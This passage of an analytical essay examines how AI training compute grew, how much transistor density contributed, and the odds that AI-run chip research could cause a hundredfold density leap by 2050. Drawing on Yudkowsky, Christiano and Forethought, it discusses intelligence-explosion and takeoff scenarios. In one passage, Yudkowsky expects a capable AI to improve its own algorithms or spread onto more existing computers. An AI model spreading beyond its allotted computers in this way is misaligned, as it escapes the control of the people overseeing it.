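|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Two chips in one processor | – | 2 | 8% |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

Some of this gain is theoretical. Few programmers used the feature that skips zeros, and without it the total gain is about 2,400-fold. The figure also compares 4-bit operations with the 32-bit operations of 2012. For work that still needs 16-bit numbers, the B200 is only about 630 times as fast as the processor at the start of Dally's series.

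Dally based the factor of three for the manufacturing process on performance per watt rather than density. He noted that the metal pitch had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three. A threefold reduction in length would raise density about ninefold. A chip from Nvidia's 2012 generation had 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, or 13 million per square millimetre. On the assumed area, the B200 has about ten times that density.

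Dally probably attributes too little of the gain to density. At the density of 2012, the B200's two chips would have held only about 21 billion transistors, the same number as the V100. The V100 reached 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a twentieth of the B200's speed. Smaller transistors made room for many more matrix units, but Dally attributes much of that gain to the design. Counting the full tenfold increase in density raises density's share of the gain per processor from 13% to 27%.

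Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this account, because it designs its processors but TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* calls the thousandfold gain Huang's Law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The V100 is good evidence that design can greatly improve performance without denser transistors, though it is only one generation.

### From one processor to a training run

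Training compute has grown much faster than the speed of any processor. Dally's slides show a ten-million-fold rise between 2012 and 2024, or a factor of 3.8 a year. Asterisk cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that it rose about a hundred-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 5.3 a year. The rate depends on which models one picks for the first and last years, but a factor of five a year is a reasonable round figure.

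Dally's slides also give growth of 40 times a year for models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That rate can only describe a short period, because four and a half years of it would produce more growth than his chart shows for all twelve years.

The amount of computing in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of processors × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time

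AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of Dally's chart, trained on two Nvidia processors for about two weeks. Dally attributes 5,000-fold of the growth since then to faster processors and the remaining 2,000-fold to using more of them. On a logarithmic scale, the number of processors accounts for nearly half the growth and the manufacturing process for 7%.

That division gives the processors a high share of the growth because it assumes 4-bit arithmetic and full use of the feature for skipping zeros. If a large model of 2024 instead trained on H100s with 16-bit numbers, each H100 would be about 250 times as fast as the 2012 processor, which leaves a factor of 40,000 for everything else. Longer training accounts for some of it. Asterisk reported that the biggest models took six months to train, 13 times as long as AlexNet. The remaining factor of about 3,000 would have to come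 from more processors and better use of them.

Thousands of processors can work on one model because engineers can divide the job in several ways. They can give each processor a copy of the model and a different part of the training data, then combine the resulting updates to the model after every batch. If the model is too large for one processor, they can split its matrices between several, or give each processor a few of its layers. These methods require the processors to exchange data constantly, so fast connections between them matter almost as much as fast arithmetic.

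Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that AI processors' performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. At that rate, if training compute grows fivefold each year and runs stay the same length, a developer must spend about 3.6 times as much on its largest run each year as it did the year before (5 ÷ 1.39). Chu and colleagues value the coming build-out of Rubin systems alone at $500 billion.

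Density's share of the growth in training compute follows from the two growth rates. A quantity that doubles every three years grows 1.26-fold a year, so with fivefold growth in compute the share is:

ln 1.26 ÷ ln 5 = 0.23 ÷ 1.61 = 14%

Actual processor densities lead to the same estimate. Density rose about tenfold between 2012 and 2024 while training compute rose ten-million-fold, so density accounts for one of the seven orders of magnitude, or 14%. The exact match is partly luck, because both quantities grew more slowly than the round figures used in the earlier estimate. The density of TSMC's logic has doubled only every four to six years since 2020, and at that pace density contributes 7% to 11% of fivefold annual growth in compute.

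If transistor density stopped growing and everything else continued as before, training compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of fivefold (5 ÷ 1.26). That direct effect would be modest, but the indirect effect could be larger, because designers would no longer get extra room for matrix units and on-chip memory.

### What would a hundredfold leap be worth?

If a hundredfold leap in density multiplied training compute by a hundred, it would bring forward later levels of compute by:

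ln 100 ÷ ln 5 = 2.9 years

At Dally's slower rate of 3.8 times a year, training compute grows a hundredfold in 3.4 years. Density would take about 20 years to rise that much if it doubled every three years. A hundredfold leap in density looks smaller in terms of AI because training compute already grows that much about every three years without one. The leap would still be a shock to anyone planning around steady growth, since three years of hardware progress would arrive at once.

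Developers would be unlikely to get the whole benefit. The table shows how power and memory could reduce it.

| Case | Gain in computing | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold leap, passed on in full | 100 | 2.9 |
| Hundredfold leap, same power and voltage | 10 | 1.4 |
| Hundredfold leap, memory transfers still take as long | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Tenfold leap, same power and voltage | 3.2 | 0.7 |

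If every length on a chip is cut tenfold but the voltage cannot fall, the chip does only about ten times as much computing for the same power. Designers could let each processor use more power, as Nvidia has done since the V100, but the data centre's total power supply is limited. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin processors at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, which implies about 40,000 processors. If each processor became a hundred times as fast and used ten times the power, the site could run only 4,000 of them, and its total computing would rise tenfold.

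Energy efficiency is already improving slowly for some kinds of computation. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, and Rubin at full power performs about 1.7 trillion. The improvement on 8-bit numbers is larger, about 2.7-fold, because Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for short number formats.

Faster arithmetic does not shorten the time a processor spends waiting for data. An Asterisk article written soon after GPT-4's release estimated that even efficient training runs spent 40% of their time on memory transfers. If the other 60% became a hundred times faster, the run would take 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 100 = 0.406 of its former time, making it only about 2.5 times faster. Waiting is a larger problem when a model generates text, because the processor must read the model's stored numbers again for each new word or piece of a word. Reading Rubin's full 288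 gigabytes of memory once takes 13 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each reading.

A leap in transistor density would probably relieve part of this bottleneck, because denser chips could also hold more memory next to the arithmetic units. With a hundred times as much on-chip memory, a processor would fetch data from outside far less often. But SRAM density, which has stalled, would first have to start rising again.

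A leap in transistor density could quickly raise total AI computing even while most processors in use were still old ones. If new processors are a hundred times as fast, replacing 1% of the installed ones doubles total computing, and replacing 4% raises it fivefold, which matches a normal year's growth in training compute. A developer would need still fewer for a single very large training run, since a few thousand new processors could match several hundred thousand old ones if their memory and connections kept up.

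Chipmakers would also get far more transistors from each wafer, so the supply of logic might grow quickly once yields were good. Shortages would be more likely in stacked memory, which manufacturers already have trouble producing at the speed Nvidia wants. Designing the new processors would take time too. Dally estimates that a new graphics processor takes about 3,000 person-years of work, and transistors this different would probably require more than revising an existing design.

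### Can AI computing keep growing without density?

Some researchers expect the slowdown in density to slow computing as a whole. Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues studied five fields that rely on heavy computation, including weather forecasting and protein folding, and attributed between 49% and 94% of the improvement in them to more computing power. Thompson told MIT News that the gains from Moore's law were so large that other kinds of innovation could not replace them in many fields. AI may be an exception, because its market is large enough to pay for specialised processors and most of its computation is one operation.

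Soft Machines raises a different objection, that specialised design and packaging may bring diminishing returns and that buying more chips is a linear way to meet exponentially growing demand. The number of chips can in fact grow exponentially for as long as spending does. But spending that rises 3.6-fold a year is 47 times as high after three years, and no company's budget can grow like that for long.

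Dally's figures support the first part of this objection. Shorter numbers and more powerful instructions together gave a 400-fold gain in twelve years, but neither can improve much more. A 4-bit number can be halved only twice, to a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, as the step from 8 to 4 bits does on Rubin, that would give a fourfold gain, assuming that models still worked. Fetching and decoding instructions now adds only about 11% to energy use, so eliminating it would save little. In 2024 Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, skipping zeros and moving less data, compared with a gain he put at 1,250-fold over the previous twelve years.

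Predictions of a slowdown have also failed. Asterisk described a scenario in which memory bandwidth kept growing at its historical rate. Training compute could then grow only threefold by 2030, and a model like GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The bandwidth of stacked memory grew much faster than the scenario assumed, rising about sevenfold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin.

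Rubin's specialised design, which those who expect fast growth to continue can point to, still relied partly on transistor density. Chu and colleagues explain its 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit arithmetic over Blackwell, the B200's generation, as the product of 1.4 times as many cores, matrix units twice as wide and a clock 1.25 times as fast. The extra cores and wider units needed more transistors, and Nvidia got most of those from a denser process. The processor also uses about twice as much power, so the design did not escape the limit on power.

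Better algorithms could make up for slower hardware, because they reduce the computing a given result requires. In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models, and described a language model that Nvidia made by removing parts of a larger model and training the remainder to imitate it. The smaller model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3 on four groups of tests after training on 0.4 trillion pieces of text instead of 15 trillion. The comparison leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, so it is stronger evidence that copying a capability can take less computing than that creating one can.

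The record of the past decade supports the view that AI computing can grow without much help from transistor density. Growth will be harder to sustain over the next decade, because two of the main substitutes for density are nearly used up and the others depend on money, electricity and research into algorithms. Because density contributes at most about a seventh of the growth, a slowdown in any of these could easily matter more than if transistors stopped shrinking altogether.

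## Could AI-run research cause a leap, and what odds does one deserve?

AI-run research could make density grow much faster, though probably through ordinary gains that arrive more often. Based on past generations, estimates of the chance of a leap in the next generation range from less than 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 22. All of them assume that the research process stays much as it is. A rough estimate that allows for AI changing the process is about 1% by 2050, though anything from 0.05% to 10% would be reasonable.

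### Does Moore's law depend on the speed of engineers?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the doubling time of transistor density "should be a function of the engineers". People whose brains run at a roughly constant speed worked out how to make each generation of chips, and the time they needed set the pace. If much faster minds did the same work, there would be no reason to expect density to keep to the old schedule. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate.

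He illustrates the argument with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months when people do the research. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes 9 months and the third 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Computing speed would become infinite after three years. With the 33-month doubling time that Burg and Ausubel measured for density, the same series adds up to five and a half years. The sum assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and nothing else. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the numbers or the shape of the curve. He claims only that progress should run well above the old trend once researchers can speed up their own thinking.

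Yudkowsky concludes that physics would allow minds that think at least a million times as fast as humans. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, so he finds it absurd to expect such minds to need another 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

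Forecasters who prefer to extrapolate reasonably point out that engineers have measured density for six decades, but nobody has measured how difficult each generation is or how the time it takes depends on the speed of the researchers. These forecasters take the "outside view", which means they rely on the record of similar cases and distrust detailed theories about why the next case will be different. Yudkowsky answers with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas, that even a very regular trend can break when its causes change. Unemployment and inflation once moved in opposite directions with some regularity, but the relation shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations.

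Another objection is that engineers already design chips on computers, so the historical trend includes some of this feedback. An earlier essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and rejects the idea that they would add transistors only as fast as engineers did that year. If that is right, most of the progress since then has come from knowledge and other tools. Better design software alone would therefore change the trend only modestly, so Yudkowsky's argument needs AI to take over the engineers' thinking.

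### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects much smoother change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his long debate with Yudkowsky, which grew out of Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that most technologies combine many small inventions and usually still work, but less well, when some are missing. When many well-funded groups compete, one of them will build and sell a less capable version first. Sudden gains are more common in neglected fields. The Wright brothers got far ahead in powered flight partly because few others were working on it.

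Chipmaking is a nearly ideal case for this argument because the industry spends enormous sums, several companies compete, and each partial advance has a buyer. Multiple patterning, for instance, gave chipmakers part of EUV's benefit years earlier. Christiano named modern semiconductors as an example of gradual progress.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI researchers. Before an AI system can make chip research ten times as fast, a weaker one will make it 20% faster, and chipmakers will use that one too. Density growth should then pick up noticeably over several generations before density could leap in a single generation. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, but he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

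Yudkowsky thinks this logic can fail when there is a threshold. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. While k was below 1, every burst of neutrons died away. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in the design could therefore start exponential growth, and no amount of competition would have made the change gradual.

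Density has shown no such threshold in six decades, probably because it depends on several things improving together. But AI could have one. If AI systems suddenly became able to do research without human help, chipmakers might get very capable researchers with little warning. How fast density then rose would depend on how much of the work is thinking.

### What faster thinking cannot shorten

A wafer of advanced chips spends months in the factory, and a new plant takes years to build. If a test wafer takes three months and each round of testing depends on the results of the last, engineers can complete only eight rounds in two years. They can test many variants side by side and try out single steps much faster, but they can't learn whether a complete process works until the wafers are finished.

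A simple formula gives the effect on the speed of research. If a share w of the time goes on waiting for physical work, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
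| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Based on Bloom and colleagues' data, a hundredfold leap in one two-year generation would take an estimated 11 or 12 times as much research as the latest doubling. Speeding up thinking tenfold could not achieve that. Even if thinking took no time, the leap would be possible only if physical work now takes up no more than about 8% of research time.

Nobody seems to have measured this share for chip research, but Yudkowsky proposes a rough test. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast would mostly mean more time waiting for equipment. Chip factories run day and night because their machines are so expensive, so by this test process research looks more like particle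 physics than like the work of an ordinary laboratory. Chip design is different, since most of it happens on computers.

AI could reduce the waiting by replacing some experiments with simulations, choosing the remaining ones better and learning more from each result. Very fast minds would also have an advantage over a larger workforce, because many discoveries have to be made in sequence and can't be divided among more researchers. Yudkowsky points out that Intel has not simply hired twice as many researchers to bring out generations twice as fast.

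Yudkowsky accepts that slow equipment could hold back an intelligence explosion and compares such equipment to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, which kept the reaction's doubling time at two minutes. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same neutron multiplication factor.

He also no longer expects Moore's law to matter much, though he made the best-known argument that AI could break the density trend. An AI could improve its own algorithms or spread to more of the existing computers, and he expects it to skip investing in conventional chip factories unless these quicker options run out.

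The bypass Yudkowsky has in mind is molecular manufacturing. He wrote in 2013 that if protein structure prediction could be solved by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do, and six years later no one has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. This is only a partial test, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would also design the machines, and AlphaFold 2 only predicts structures. But it suggests that solving the prediction problem removes less of the difficulty than he expected.

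### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, do the research that improves chips, or run the robots that build and operate chip plants. The paper uses effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency, to measure the room for growth.

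| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make enough chips | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | years to build new plants | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

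Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate software research before chip research, because much of the knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies, the tasks are more varied, and experiments need physical equipment. Some improvements in chip technology also reach production sooner than others. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but an improved ASML machine has to be built and installed first. They estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from such chips, which has been doubling every 12 months or so.

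Their 65% is the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. It is not the chance of a leap, or even of rapid growth in density. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. If research effort grows in proportion to output and there are no delays, each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 5, each takes 57% as long. With r = 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 it slows.

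Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for chip technology has historically been about 5, measured in computing per dollar. They expect it to be lower in future because that figure reflects spending on equipment as well as on cognitive work, and because chips are approaching physical limits.

For density alone, r is lower. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the effective number of researchers doubled about every ten years. Density doubled three to four times per decade at the long-run pace, but would double only about twice at the pace since 2020. At fixed voltage and power, each doubling of density also yields only half a doubling of computing. At the recent pace, each doubling of researchers therefore yields about one doubling of computing, so r is about 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. This assumes that research effort is still growing at its old rate, which is uncertain,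 but it suggests that density would contribute little to the chip technology loop and that most of any acceleration would have to come from better designs and lower energy use.

The six orders of magnitude refer to energy efficiency rather than transistor density, and only about two of them are available with current kinds of chip. The rest would require engineers to approach Landauer's limit. AI could therefore greatly increase the computing that chips deliver without making transistors much smaller, as Nvidia's engineers did with the V100.

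### Faster generations or larger ones?

Faster research doesn't necessarily bring a leap. Suppose AI cut the interval between generations from two years to three months, and each generation still doubled density. Density would rise a hundredfold in 20 months. That would be an extraordinary break with history, but no single generation would pass even the tenfold test.

A leap becomes plausible if research speeds up much more than construction does. Suppose AI completes 12 years' worth of today's research every year, while a plant still takes three years to build. By the time a plant opens, AI will have produced 36 years' worth of results since the company chose its process, which will be badly out of date. A manufacturer that expects this might skip several generations and aim for a much later one. The construction delays that slow the feedback loop would then make each step larger.

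Manufacturers would still have good reasons to take smaller steps. Engineers learn how to raise yield by running a process in volume. A company that skipped generations would lose that experience and risk the kind of trouble Intel had at 10 nm, while its competitors could upgrade their existing plants. AI might also shorten construction. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which rapid progress in software comes first and greatly reduces the delays in making chips. Manufacturers would then have less reason to skip generations, and density would probably rise in a quick series of modest steps.

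### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies offer some evidence on how often large jumps occur. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, compiles data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A "robust" jump is one that clearly departs from a well-established trend.

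The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 20 were robust and 14 were both robust and large. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. Because the researchers picked promising cases, they treat such figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

Nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of messages by roughly 2,000 years. Both worked on a different principle from the methods they replaced. The researchers found no jump of even ten years in the energy of particle accelerators, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or the performance of telecommunications cables. Transistor density is not among the listed cases, but it more closely resembles telecommunications, where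 a large industry kept up fast exponential growth for decades.

The 1.4% does not apply directly to transistor density, because a large jump looks small when measured in years of progress on a fast trend. If density doubles every two years, a hundredfold leap within one two-year generation delivers about 13 years of progress, which puts density only about 11 years ahead of the trend.

| Doubling time | Length of generation | Hundredfold leap | Tenfold step |
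|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 11 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
| 33 months | 2 years | 16 years ahead | 7 years ahead |
| 5 years | 3 years | 30 years ahead | 14 years ahead |

By AI Impacts' definition, a hundredfold leap would be a moderate jump in every row of the table, and a tenfold leap would count only at today's slow pace. With a two-year doubling time, density would have to rise about two quadrillion-fold in one generation to qualify as a large jump. Much smaller changes qualify when the trend is slow. A new superconductor in 1987 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by about 57 kelvin, which counts as a 140-year jump because the record had been rising by only 0.41 kelvin a year.

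The closest comparison is therefore with all 20 robust jumps of ten years or more. If their frequency scales with their number, they make up about 2% of new data points. The rate is probably well below that for an industry with as much competition and investment as chipmaking.

### Two estimates from past generations

The simplest way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. After n trials with no success, the chance of success on the next one is:

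1 ÷ (n + 2)

The industry has gone through about 20 generations since 1971 without a leap. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance of a leap in the next generation and a 22% chance of at least one in the next six.

These figures are too high for anyone who knows something about chips. The rule first assumes that every frequency is equally likely, so it puts the chance of a leap at one half before the first generation. A more sensible starting point would be the 2% from AI Impacts' data. Treating that as one jump in 50 earlier trials and adding 20 generations without one gives a chance of 1 in 70. The rule also ignores how close past generations came to a leap, so it would give the same answer if the largest gain on record were 90-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

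A random-walk model uses the size of each gain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied such a model to historical data on 53 technologies, mostly to forecast costs. In its basic form, applied to density, it is:

log of next density = log of current density + average gain + random shock

Their version also allows neighbouring shocks to be correlated. To test it, they made forecasts from the earlier part of each record and compared them with what happened next. The errors for many technologies followed the same distribution, so the model gives both a forecast and an estimate of its likely error.

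Intel's six density gains from 90 nm to 10 nm, in the 2018 version of its figures, allow a rough calculation. They average 2.03-fold, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.24, so a gain one standard deviation above average is about 2.6-fold and one below is 1.6-fold. A hundredfold gain lies 16 standard deviations above the average. The table gives the chance per generation, calculated in two ways. The first uses a normal distribution and treats the average and spread as known exactly. The second uses Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating both from only six gains.

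| Gain in one generation | Standard deviations above average | Normal distribution | Student's t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold or more | 6.6 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100-fold or more | 16 | 1 in 10⁵⁸ | 1 in 80,000 |

The huge difference between the last two columns shows how little we can learn about extreme events from six gains. Data on 53 technologies can't test a claim about a 1-in-80,000 event either. The calculation does establish that ordinary variation between generations would almost never produce a leap. It probably overstates even that small chance, because it ignores physical limits and the much smaller gains of recent years. If a leap comes, its cause will probably be something absent from the historical record.

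### What if AI changes the research?

Both methods lose their basis if AI takes over the research, because human engineers developed all 20 past generations. There are no trials yet for generations developed by AI, and with n = 0 Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, which reflects only the lack of data. The random-walk model treats a hundredfold gain as a 16-standard-deviation event, but such a gain could become the average outcome if research became 12 times as fast and manufacturers put all the results into one generation.

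*Wright's law* relates progress to the total amount produced so far, which is closer to forecasting from effort than from the calendar. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than a trend over time. The errors of the two methods are usually similar in size and direction, probably because production tends to grow steadily, so experience rises with time. AI could break that link by fitting decades of research into a few years, and the two methods would then give very different forecasts. The historical data can't show which would be right, which is also why the dispute between Yudkowsky and those who extrapolate is so hard to resolve.

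Yudkowsky complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases and gets a different answer. The range from 1 in 22 to 1 in 80,000 supports his complaint. An alternative, used below, is to divide the question into conditions that must all hold and guess the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI makes research on chip manufacturing about 12 times as fast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
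| A process a hundred times as dense then proves practical | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| A manufacturer gets there in a single generation | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

The middle guess for AI reflects its rapid progress and the amount of physical work in chip research. The second row is low because flat chips lack the room and very tall stacks would overheat. For the third, competition and the need to learn from production favour several smaller steps. The low and high columns exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

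A tenfold step would be easier. It would take only four or five times as much research as the latest doubling, might need about ten layers instead of a hundred, and would require a manufacturer to skip fewer generations. Guesses of 60%, 50% and 15% for the same three conditions give a chance of about 5% by 2050.
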